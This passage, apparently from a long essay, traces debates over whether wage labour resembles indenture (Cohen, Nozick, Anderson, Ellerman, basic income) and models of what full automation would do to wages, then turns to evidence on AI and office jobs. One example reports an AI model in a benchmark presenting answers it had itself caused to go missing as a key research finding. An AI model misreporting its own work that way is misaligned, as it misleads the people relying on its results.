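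In Louisiana the Knights tried to put this into practice. Sugar workers there, most of them black, earned about 50 cents a day, paid in pasteboard tickets they could spend only at overpriced plantation stores. In November 1887 thousands of them went on strike, and one organiser hoped they would soon lease a plantation and run it as a cooperative. The state militia broke the strike and forced many of the strikers into the town of Thibodaux. White vigilantes spent three days there killing unarmed workers and their families, and nobody made a credible count of the dead.

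### Leaving a job and leaving wage labour

The philosopher G. A. Cohen took seriously the objection that workers don't have to sell their labour if some of them become their own bosses. In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), he wrote that the law in modern capitalist countries entitles everyone "to work for no one", but that most people lack the power to live that way.

Cohen explained how both could be true in an earlier essay, *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983). Ten people are in a locked room with one key. Any of them can use it to leave, but the door will then shut for good behind that person. Each is free to leave only as long as none of the others does, so at least nine must stay. Cohen called this collective unfreedom.

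The same reasoning applies to small businesses, which were Cohen's main example of a way out. Suppose a town has 1,000 employees and enough customers for 50 more shops, and only 30 of the employees are trying to open one. Any one of the other 970 could still join them, so each has a way out, but at least 950 must remain employees. An immigrant who arrived with nothing and now owns a grocery is evidence that this immigrant had a way out, not that all employees could leave wage work together.

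Collective unfreedom is often harmless, however. A town cannot support 1,000 dentists, for example, but nobody thinks this puts its residents in bondage. Cohen's argument shows that most people cannot leave wage labour together, but a separate argument is needed to show that being stuck in it is bad. The Knights would have said it is bad because wage workers are subject to a boss.

Philosophers also dispute who is unfree in the locked room if each person could walk out. Some answer that each is subject to the others, any of whom could take the key first. Applied to employment, this has the awkward result that a worker's main oppressors are other workers who might open a shop. It seems better to say that the problem is how few people can leave, and to ask who or what keeps that number small. If Khosla's forecast of 50 million tiny American businesses came true, many more workers could leave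 wage labour, provided the new owners did not end up depending on one big customer.

### Nozick's reply

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick denied that having only bad options makes a choice involuntary. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined twenty-six men and twenty-six women who all want to marry and agree about which members of the other sex are most desirable. The two favourites marry each other, then the next two, and so on down to the last pair, who can marry each other or nobody. Each would have preferred any of the other twenty-five. Nozick held that they still marry voluntarily, because everyone who turned them down had a right to do so.

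Nozick applied the same test to a worker, Z, who must take a job or starve. He argued that Z's decision to work is voluntary if everybody else acted voluntarily and within their rights, even though their choices have left Z with nothing better. He added that natural limits do not make a choice involuntary either, so a man who would rather fly to the shops still walks there voluntarily.

The example is persuasive about marriage because nobody has a right to a particular spouse. But whether Z has a right to some of the food is what is in dispute, and the test assumes the answer. Cohen objected that the test also gives strange results about force in other cases. When a court rightly sends a murderer to prison, everyone involved in imprisoning him acts within their rights, so the test implies that he is not forced to stay there, which would be a bizarre thing to say.

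Nozick's test also gives actual employers less support than it first appears to, because it depends on how they acquired their property. By his standard, the surviving sugar workers of Thibodaux did not return to the plantations voluntarily, because other people had killed their neighbours and ended their hope of leasing land. Elsewhere in the book, Nozick accepted that past injustices in the acquisition of property call for a remedy, but he did not work out what that would mean for the victims' descendants. Anyone who relies on Nozick to defend today's labour market has to address that history as well as the worker's agreement to the contract.

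Most of the indentures that migrants signed in London would be valid under Nozick's test, as under the Illinois judges', because the migrants' poor options did not result from anyone violating their rights. Nozick even thought a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery. Anyone who thinks workers should keep the right to quit, whatever contract they sign, needs an argument based on more than whether they consented when they signed it.

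### The employer as a government

Elizabeth Anderson, an American philosopher, is more concerned with what happens after the worker signs the contract. In her 2015 Tanner Lectures, *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government*, she calls a government private when the people under it must obey its orders but have no say in how it runs. By that definition, most firms are private governments. In a later preface to the Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'*, she wrote that American law makes employers "dictators of their workplaces", with power that extends to their employees' off-duty lives.

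TheCollector's *Elizabeth Anderson* gives examples of how far American employers' power reaches. They can test staff for drugs taken at the weekend, require certain hairstyles, press employees to support particular political candidates, and fire people for what they post online in their own time. State laws restrict some of this, but nearly everywhere in the United States an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason. Many European countries require a reason, so Anderson's description fits American workers better than, say, German ones.

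Nozick argued against the general idea that people should have a say in decisions that greatly affect them. His example was the conductor Arturo Toscanini, whose orchestra depended on his fame. If he retired, most of its musicians would have had to take worse jobs, but they had no right to vote on his retirement. That seems correct, but Toscanini was deciding what to do with his own time, unlike a manager who tells a clarinettist what to post on Facebook.

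Economists more often reply that competition limits employers' power. In *Tanner lecture comment* (2015), the economist Tyler Cowen disagreed with the lectures' economics and said he would put practical trade-offs at the centre of the argument. On the standard economic view, a firm that bullies its staff has to pay more to keep them. If workers would accept lower pay for more freedom, firms could profit by offering it.

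How well this works depends on how readily workers leave. Let *ε* be the percentage of its workforce that a firm eventually loses if it cuts pay by 1%. In the textbook model, a firm that sets wages to maximise profit pays

*wage* = *value of an extra worker's output* × *ε*/(1 + *ε*).

If *ε* is 19, workers receive 95% of the value they add, and if it is 4, they receive 80%. A petty rule that workers dislike as much as a 1% pay cut drives away about as many of them as the pay cut would, so a firm can impose such rules more easily when *ε* is low. Non-competes, tied visas and a shortage of savings all lower *ε*.

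Cetty's *Talking About Private Government* reports Anderson's view that exit is viable for only a small minority. This is much more plausible as a claim about leaving private government altogether than as a claim about changing employers. Americans quit about three million jobs a month in 2025, but most people who quit go to work for another firm with similar powers. Quitting without a new job lined up is also risky, because unemployment benefits mainly protect workers who are dismissed. Most American states deny them to people who leave voluntarily without what the law considers a good reason.

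Competition and the right to quit therefore limit mistreatment of workers more effectively than Anderson implies by comparing employers to dictators, but they do less to give workers a say in the rules.

### Ellerman's case against renting people

The economist David Ellerman thinks the employment contract would be invalid even if workers were well paid, well treated and free to leave. He calls it the renting of persons and wants to abolish it. In *Contract* (2021), he points out that writers since antiquity have defended slavery by contract, so opponents of slavery could not rely on consent alone. They needed the idea of an inalienable right, which a person cannot give up even willingly.

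Ellerman's argument for treating employment the same way, in *Abolish Human Rentals* (2015), starts from a difference between people and tools. Someone who rents out a van can hand it over, and if the customer uses it in a robbery without the owner's knowledge, only the customer is responsible. Workers cannot hand over their own actions. If an employer orders a driver to help with the robbery and the driver knowingly does so, a court will hold both responsible, even though the employer had hired the driver for the day. Ellerman says employees are jointly responsible for what they produce in lawful work too. Yet the law treats them like rented tools, because the employer alone owns the product and owes the costs of making it. He concludes that the employment contract is a pretence, since nobody can make the transfer it describes.

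Ellerman also compares firms with states. According to a summary by STIAS, a South African research institute, *Neo-Abolitionism* (2019) distinguishes contracts in which people delegate power to a representative from contracts in which they give it up. A mayor governs on behalf of the residents, but a manager does not act on behalf of the staff. Like the Knights, Ellerman proposes that every firm belong to the people who work in it.

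Burczak (2021), in *David Ellerman's Neo-Abolitionism*, notes that it will be hard to persuade people of this. Neighbours at a barbecue would be outraged to hear that the local grocery was holding someone as a slave, but not to meet its salaried butcher. The familiarity of wage labour is weak evidence that it is acceptable, since few people in 1750 would have been shocked to meet an indentured servant either.

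A more serious difficulty is the step from responsibility to ownership. The fact that the driver in the robbery cannot give away his guilt does not show that a baker cannot agree in advance to give away the bread. People routinely transfer things they are responsible for making. Ellerman needs the additional principle that those who produce something must be its first owners, and that no contract may arrange otherwise, which is far more controversial than the point about guilt. Employees may also prefer a fixed wage to a share in a business that could fail. Ellerman does at least identify a similarity between employees and indentured servants, since both work under another person's direction to make things that person will own.

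### The means to refuse a job

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, an advocate of basic income, argues that people are compelled to work for wages when they have no acceptable way to refuse. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), he distinguishes formal freedom, which requires secure rights and self-ownership, from real freedom, which also requires the means to do what one might want to do. A penniless person is formally free to turn down a job cleaning offices at night, but has little real freedom to do so. Van Parijs therefore favours the highest basic income that a society can sustain, paid even to people who choose not to work.

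In *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), Karl Widerquist argues that a free person must have the power to refuse to work for others, which he calls "the power to say no". His explanation of why most people lack this power also answers Nozick, who had asked whether someone alone on a desert island, who must work to survive, works voluntarily. The islander can pick coconuts without anyone's permission, but for a propertyless person in a modern country, every tree belongs to somebody and the police will enforce the owner's claim. Both need to eat, but property law forces the propertyless person to get food through an owner. Widerquist thinks a society that imposes such rules owes people enough to live on in return.

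Critics object that someone has to pay for a basic income. Nozick compared taxes on earnings to forced labour, because they make people work some hours for other people's purposes. If he was right, a basic income would free an office cleaner from having to take a job by forcing an accountant to work partly for the cleaner's benefit. The objection is strongest against an income tax. A tax on land or natural resources takes part of the value that owners enjoy because the law keeps everyone else out, and the accountant could avoid it by owning less. Even under an income tax, the accountant could pay less by working fewer hours or taking a different job. The tax is still a burden, but a much lighter one than having to find an employer or go hungry.

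The size of the payment matters more than what it is called. An income of $1,000 a month comes to $12,000 a year, below the US government's 2025 poverty guideline of $15,650 for a person living alone. Somebody with that income could go a few more weeks without a job, work part-time or share a flat with friends, but in an expensive city they would probably still need a job before long.

Ordinary wage labour most clearly resembles indenture in that people accept another person's orders because their other options are so poor. A secure income large enough to live on would remove that feature. It would also help with the bargaining that worried the Knights, because workers could afford to wait. Wage labour already lacks indenture's other main features: the legal bar on leaving, the regular sale of contracts and the fixed term.

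Employers would still have authority over their workers, but it would be weaker. A retired bookkeeper who volunteers at a food bank also follows instructions, and nobody calls that servitude, because she can go home whenever she likes. Paid work would become more like this for people who did not much mind losing their jobs. A nurse who loved nursing would still have a lot to lose if her manager disliked her politics, and would need laws against unfair dismissal or some say in how the hospital was run. Ellerman's complaint would still apply in full, because the hospital would own what its staff produced, however rich they were.

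A secure income would not remove the legal ties either. It might help a dog groomer pay off her training debt, but an engineer with a non-compete would still have to stay out of the industry until it expired. Farm workers on temporary visas, whose situation is perhaps the closest to indenture, might not qualify for the income at all.

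## What full automation would do to wages

In Korinek and Juelfs's model, falling wages could lead to leisure or destitution, depending on a person's other income. Other models of full automation mostly predict what employers would pay. Those predictions can indicate whether a wage would still be enough to live on, but not whether people would still need to earn one.

### Why machines have raised wages so far

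Machines have usually taken over some of the tasks in a job and left people the rest. Suppose a surveyor spends half the week measuring land and half advising clients, and each client needs both services. An instrument that does the measuring lets the surveyor serve twice as many clients, so each hour of the surveyor's time produces more, which economists call the productivity effect. The displacement effect works against it. All surveyors now compete to give advice, and if clients don't want that much more of it, the pay for advising falls.

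The effect on wages depends partly on which tasks are automated. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes two cases from the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. Accounting software took over the simpler tasks of bookkeeping clerks. The remaining work was more specialised, so fewer people qualified for it and wages rose. Inventory systems took over the harder tasks of warehouse workers, which opened the job to more people and lowered its pay.

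The American labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). The paper estimates that more automation would lower the share further while still raising average pay, though it could also increase inequality and cut wages in some sectors.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show how this could end. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that the machines' reach extends to harder tasks each year. Let Φ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour, in units such that one unit of either gets the same amount of a task done. Workers earn more than the machines that could replace them only while

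*K*/*L* > Φ/(1 − Φ).

The model starts with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour and machines that can do 61% of tasks. If capital did not grow, labour would lose its premium once machines could do 82% of tasks (4.6/5.6). Beyond that point, the tasks only people can do would no longer employ everyone, so some people would have to take work that machines also do, at the machines' price. In one example with ten units of capital per unit of labour, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85% as machines take over roughly the next tenth. Wages could therefore fall suddenly even after two centuries of growth.

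More capital pushes back the point at which automation starts to lower wages, because it makes the remaining human work more productive. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out that automation can outpace investment and lower wages even if machines never learn to do everything.

### The price of replacing a worker

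In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, works out where wages would settle in the long run. He assumes that AGI exists, meaning that some finite amount of computing power, including robots and their energy for physical work, could do any kind of work. He also assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit.

For each task, the amount of work done is

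*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*,

where *L* is the number of people doing it, *Q* is the computing power assigned to it, and *α* is the computing power needed to match one person. If matching a translator takes 10¹⁶ flops (arithmetic operations per second), then 3 × 10¹⁶ flops add as much translation as three translators.

Restrepo then separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed without holding back growth or becoming ever more expensive. His examples of bottleneck work include energy, food, logistics and science. He counts hospitality, crafts, customer support and perhaps academic economics as supplementary.

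In this model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. If only people produced energy, for example, the rest of the economy would expand as computing power grew, but energy output would not. Extra energy would become increasingly valuable until it was worth using computers to produce it. People may always do some supplementary work, because computing power is more valuable elsewhere.

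After that, employing a person is worth only the computing power it saves. The wage of someone with skill *s* settles at

*W*(*s*) = *A* × CEU(*s*).

CEU, or compute-equivalent units, is the computing power needed to replace the worker in the most computation-heavy task they can do, and *A* is the value of what one more unit of computing power produces. If replacing the translator takes 10¹⁶ flops, and that much computing power could earn $30 an hour in another use, the translator earns $30 an hour, or $3 if it could earn only $3. People doing supplementary work that firms have not automated earn less than the formula gives, because otherwise firms would automate it. The formula does not show whether any of these wages is enough to live on.

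It does say that wages stop growing with the economy. Let *H* be the computing power needed to replace all workers, which is CEU(*s*) times the number of workers with each skill, added up. Then

labour share ≤ *H*/(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* now stands for the economy's total computing power. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ flops, all of today's computers at about 10²¹, and the long-run potential at up to 10⁵⁴. With the world's population rounded up to ten billion, *H* lies between 10²⁵ and 10²⁸, and the upper bound on the labour share is:

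| Total computing power (flops) | Bound if a worker equals 10¹⁵ flops | Bound if a worker equals 10¹⁸ flops |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ (today) | 99.99% | 99.99999% |
| 10²⁵ | 50% | 99.9% |
| 10²⁸ | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10⁵⁴ | practically zero | practically zero |

The top row gives an upper limit on labour's share, not a forecast that workers will get nearly everything. The limit rules out almost nothing when computers have far less computing power than all workers combined, and it applies only once computers do all the bottleneck work. When the two have equal computing power, labour can get at most half. Total computing power grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and the mid-2020s, or roughly tenfold every six years. At that pace, it would take about 24 years to reach 10²⁵ flops and 42 years to reach 10²⁸. These estimates are very rough, partly because a machine may need much more or much less computation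 than a brain to do the same job.

Wages need not fall even if labour's share of income becomes tiny. If output grew a thousandfold while the labour share fell from 60% to 0.06%, workers would earn what they earn now, while the income of capital owners would be about 2,500 times higher. People who owned no capital would still need their wages as much as before.

### Land, energy and the floor under wages

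Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI. Suppose a small group of workers with the usual mix of skills moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way. They would produce as much per person as people did before AGI. If they had been adding less than that to the AI economy, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy has already made every change that would raise output, so they must already be adding, and earning, at least as much as before.

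The proof concerns the total, so translators could be ruined while electricians gained more than the translators lost. It also starts from an economy in which computers do no work. In *Discussion*, their published comments on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation, which seems the more relevant comparison. Workers already benefit from computers that do part of their work, and they could lose some of that gain when computers do the rest.

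The proof also needs computing power and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would need fields, fuel and metal, and would have to bid for them against an economy full of machines. Barnett's argument that wages could fall below subsistence starts from inputs like these. He writes output as

*Y* = *A* *Lᵃ* *Kᵇ* *Wᶜ*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1,

where *L* now includes AI workers, *K* is other capital, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. If labour and capital both grow *n*-fold while land stays the same, the wage changes by a factor of *n*⁻ᶜ. With *c* = 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves wages. With *c* = 0.3, it cuts them by 87%. Better technology can offset this, and in the first case it only has to double productivity.

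Barnett thinks technological progress may well keep pace with the growing number of AI workers for many years, but not forever. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AI workers pushes wages down. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages had a floor because workers who earned too little starved, and the resulting shortage of labour pushed wages back up. AI workers would remove that floor because they could keep working at any wage that covered their energy, which might cost less than feeding a person.

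A shortage could also come sooner. Computing power doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking, so AI workers could multiply much faster than the railways and factories that make labour productive. In January 2025 Barnett guessed that human wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within a century.

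Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if other inputs are scarce, but expects AI to increase the supply of land and energy too. Even if it did not, he argues, total income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise. But that total could rise while a farmhand lost wages, because the farmer who owns the fields could collect higher rents.

It is uncertain how soon scarce inputs would matter. Mining is only 1.2% of American GDP, which suggests that minerals do not hold the economy back much today. But an input that is cheap now can become expensive when everything else is plentiful. When Korinek and Suh added a fixed input with a 10% share of output to a scenario of slow, steady automation, wages peaked after about ten years instead of rising forever, and labour stopped being scarce after 25 years.

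Barnett does not predict mass starvation, because people could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. People with none of these would still lack a way to support themselves.

### Who loses first, and how suddenly

The models described so far mostly concern the end state, but what happens before then may depend a good deal on the order in which machines take over different kinds of work. Tasks that feel effortless to people, such as walking over rough ground, can take a machine an enormous amount of computation. This is known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds it to Restrepo's model, with computing power growing at 20% a year. In this version, machines take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. Labour's share of income stays near one half during the eighty years between.

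Under those conditions, an accountant might have time to become a plumber, but so would every other accountant, and they would compete with the existing plumbers. The eighty-year figure also follows from the assumed cost of physical work. Korinek and Suh think progress in robotics could bring similar changes to manual jobs.

Manual workers may gain for a while. Builders on American data-centre projects earn about $81,800 a year on average, 32% more than builders on other sites, and some electricians earn $260,000, according to *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In Restrepo's theory, workers earn premiums like these for skills that the economy needs and machines lack, and the premiums disappear once machines acquire those skills.

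How suddenly automation changes wages depends on what holds it back. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a task only as computers become cheap enough, so each skill's wage changes gradually and total wages rise throughout. If firms instead lack a working method, everyone can adopt one as soon as somebody finds it. Once machines can do the last task left to people with a given skill, those people's wages drop at once to the cost of replacing them.

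Thompson and colleagues expect computing power to be the obstacle for some tasks and methods to be the obstacle for others. They note that the yearly improvement in microprocessors' performance per dollar slowed from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. But between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. Slower improvement in chips is therefore not much of a guarantee of a gentle transition.

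Korinek and Suh simulated four paths:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

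With the starting values used in the simulations, wages collapse from about 1.4 units to 0.5, a fall of nearly two-thirds. In the baseline AGI scenario, they then stay there while the economy grows by 18% a year. The direction of the change is more believable than its size, because the size follows from the assumption that one unit of capital does exactly the work of one unit of labour. Wages could recover if AI sped up research and made everyone more productive, an effect the four simulations leave out.

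The "bout of automation" may be the most relevant path for office workers, since Korinek and Suh give the rapid automation of cognitive jobs as an example of it. Wages recover because investment catches up and machines still can't do some tasks. But someone who lost an office job at 55 might reach retirement before benefiting from the recovery.

A government could avoid the collapse by slowing automation. In the 20-year scenario, a planner who stepped in from year 14 could keep wages growing indefinitely. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost everything it could have produced. Past a certain point, letting the machines work and sharing the proceeds would lose far less output, if a government could be relied on to share them.

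Some workers would also fare better than others. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into three groups. AI can replace substitutable workers, such as translators, customer-service staff and routine coders. Complementary workers, such as machine-learning engineers, help to build AI and are also useful elsewhere. Other workers, such as nurses and teachers, neither build AI nor compete with it.

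In one of their examples, the groups are equal in size, everyone earns the same at first, and substitutable and complementary workers are equally important in building AI. By the time AI has pushed the substitutable workers out of all their old tasks, the model's equations imply that output has grown by about 10%. Nurses and teachers also earn 10% more, and complementary workers earn 65% more. Substitutable workers earn 45% less, but they all still have jobs, now in the AI industry, so their loss would not show up in employment or GDP figures.

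After that point their wages rise with the economy again. If the AI industry had no use for them, their wages would keep falling. Retraining some of them as engineers would raise the pay of those who switched but would not narrow the gap between the two groups, because the AI industry would expand until the old ratio returned.

This model of partial automation assumes that AI cannot replace the engineers who build it. If it could, the engineers would lose their advantage too. Korinek and Suh model workers who differ in the hardest task they can do, and find that a shrinking group of the most capable workers could earn more and more while almost everyone else earned no more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

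### Would people still pay for people?

Many economists expect human work to survive because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary may still hire one, since an hour of typing costs the lawyer an hour of legal fees. Similarly, even if AI were better at everything, people could still do the jobs in which its advantage is smallest.

Barnett replies that the principle guarantees people something to trade but does not set its price. A job can always exist at a low enough wage, but that wage may be too low to pay for food. Restrepo adds that only one of two trading partners has to specialise. If the other is far larger, it can produce both goods and set their prices, as the AI economy would set the price of human work.

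A better reason to expect well-paid human work is that customers may want a person to do the work. The economist Imas gives the example of Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with more machines and fewer staff, decided this was a mistake, and is hiring more baristas. He predicts that cheap automation will shift spending towards what he calls the relational sector, where the person is part of what the customer buys. This sector includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and art.

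This would continue an old pattern. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, because food became cheap and people spent their higher incomes on other things. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes explain over 75% of such shifts between sectors. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Telling them that a print was the only copy raised its value by 44% if a human had made it, but by only 21% if AI had. This is good evidence that people see AI's work as easy to copy, though bids for art prints are weak evidence of what patients would pay for a human nurse.

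Restrepo thinks machines could probably imitate the human touch. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a machine matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. Such a machine might be too expensive to use, in which case therapists would keep their jobs, but at a wage no higher than the machine's cost. Thompson and colleagues respond with the example of athletes, since spectators watch sport for human struggle and achievement, which computing power can't supply. Both points seem right, but about different jobs, because a patient mainly wants to get better, while a football crowd wants to see people play.

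A mild taste for human work could in principle go a long way. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell imagines consumers whose satisfaction is

*u* = 10(1 − *e*⁻ᴷ) + (1 − *e*⁻ᴸ),

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods and *L* the amount of human services. Machines can provide ten times as much satisfaction as people can. With one unit of human services per person, labour gets 9% of all spending when there is one unit of machine-made goods, 52% when there are five, and 99% when there are ten. By then everyone has so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing, whereas human services are as scarce as ever.

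Trammell nonetheless expects labour's share to end up near zero. Land, beaches and historical artefacts will stay scarce too, and inventors will keep coming up with new machine-made things to want. Human services also take up the customer's time. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi would not choose a human driver even if the ride were free, and concerts could similarly lose their audiences to better entertainment at home. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell adds that although the rich have bought more human services than the poor since the Dark Ages, people today are hundreds of times richer than people were then and spend almost nothing on human performers. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of GDP.

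Imas and Trammell disagree less than it seems. Imas concedes that labour's share may fall, and claims only that relational work will remain a substantial part of rich economies. He counts nearly 50 million Americans already working in such sectors. Trammell is discussing labour's share of income. A small share of a huge income could still pay many nurses well, and Trammell thinks wages could well rise even as labour's share shrinks.

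The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast pointed out to Imas, however, that people would buy things from the machine economy, while machines would not buy coffee from human baristas. Money would leave the human economy unless people also owned machines or received payments from those who did. Imas is more worried about poorer countries, many of which depend on exporting standard goods to rich ones. They could lose those exports without their people becoming rich enough to pay for each other's services.

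Relational jobs might also tie workers more closely to particular people, especially if, as Collier expects, connections decide who gets them. If a few families owned most of the machines, their cooks and private tutors might earn good wages, but those with no other income would depend on staying in the families' favour.

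## What AI has done to office work so far

Full automation is still hypothetical, but American employers have had AI that can write and program since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years later, the best systems can do many office tasks but very few whole office jobs. The clearest change in employment is that large firms are hiring fewer people in their early twenties for the kinds of work AI does best. Economists still dispute how much of that change AI caused.

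### What AI can do in an office

The newest AI systems can do a lot of clerical work. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well AI models use ordinary computer programs, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

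AI does less well when the work calls for judgement. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). It marked the work by the standards it applies to employees, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch could leave the task to AI. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In November Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but none of the six models in that round fully met the employee standard on any task (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

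Work that scores 65% can still be unusable. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Somebody had to know enough about such experiments to catch the mistake. Epoch's test slightly understates what AI can do there, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

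The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects that clients paid for. It covers 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder. Human graders compare the AI's work with a professional's and count a project as automated if the AI's version is at least as good. The best system automated 2.5% of projects when the index began and 15.8% about eight months later, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Many of the projects involve architecture, animation or audio, so the index is a better guide to the prospects of freelance designers than of accountants.

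Other tests give very different figures. In the ORGWorld benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the simulated nine-hour workdays, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20% (EconoTimes, *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays*, 2026). *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) set problems in finance, law, chip design and other valuable fields, and the best model scored 12%. The scores depend so heavily on the choice of tasks and the strictness of the marking that none of them can be used as an estimate of the share of office work AI could take over.

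### Low unemployment, few new jobs

American unemployment fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026 (Carbonaro, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, 2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. Revisions took another 78,000 jobs off the figures for September and October (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Unemployment can stay low even when employers add almost no jobs, because an ageing population and lower immigration leave fewer people looking for work.

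Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. They cite a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimating that there are 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than there would be if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. The researchers think AI may be part of the reason, along with higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom.

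The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks how quickly the mix of occupations changes to look for broader upheaval. If AI were eliminating whole lines of work, workers would be changing occupations unusually fast. In October 2025 the lab found no "discernible disruption" in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release (quoted in TechRepublic's *Study*). By June 2026 the mix was changing slightly faster than it had after the arrival of office computers and the internet, but in a similar pattern, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a further analysis in October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment.

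That method could easily miss a change that affected only beginners. If every firm stopped hiring 23-year-old programmers but kept its older ones, the share of programmers in the workforce would barely fall at first.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in August 2025 and updated a year later, is the best-known study of beginners. It uses records from ADP, a payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could in principle do. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, and home health aides are among the least exposed.

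Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups rose by about 10%. Employment of these young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%, much as it did for other workers.

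The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also found tentative evidence of slower hiring in this age group, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026).

The effect of AI on employment also seems to depend on how people use it. The Anthropic Economic Index records which tasks people bring to Claude, and whether they hand over the whole task or work on it with Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in the handing over of whole tasks, but found no such decline where people mostly used AI as a collaborator. The index covers only one company's AI, but the pattern is what one would expect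 if AI were replacing beginners' work.

### Separating AI from interest rates, over-hiring and outsourcing

Fortune (2026) reported that critics have proposed other possible causes for the decline in exposed occupations, including interest rates, pandemic over-hiring and remote work. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, only months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic.

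To test the alternatives, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated an equation of this form for each age group:

*change in employment* = *a* + *b* × *AI exposure* + *c* × *other features of the occupation* + error.

Here *b* is the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Suppose interest rates were the real cause. Then exposed and unexposed occupations that were equally sensitive to interest rates should have fared alike, and adding that sensitivity to the equation should bring *b* close to zero. The results for ages 22 to 25 were:

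| Feature held constant | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Share of job postings offering remote or hybrid work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points, not clearly different from zero |

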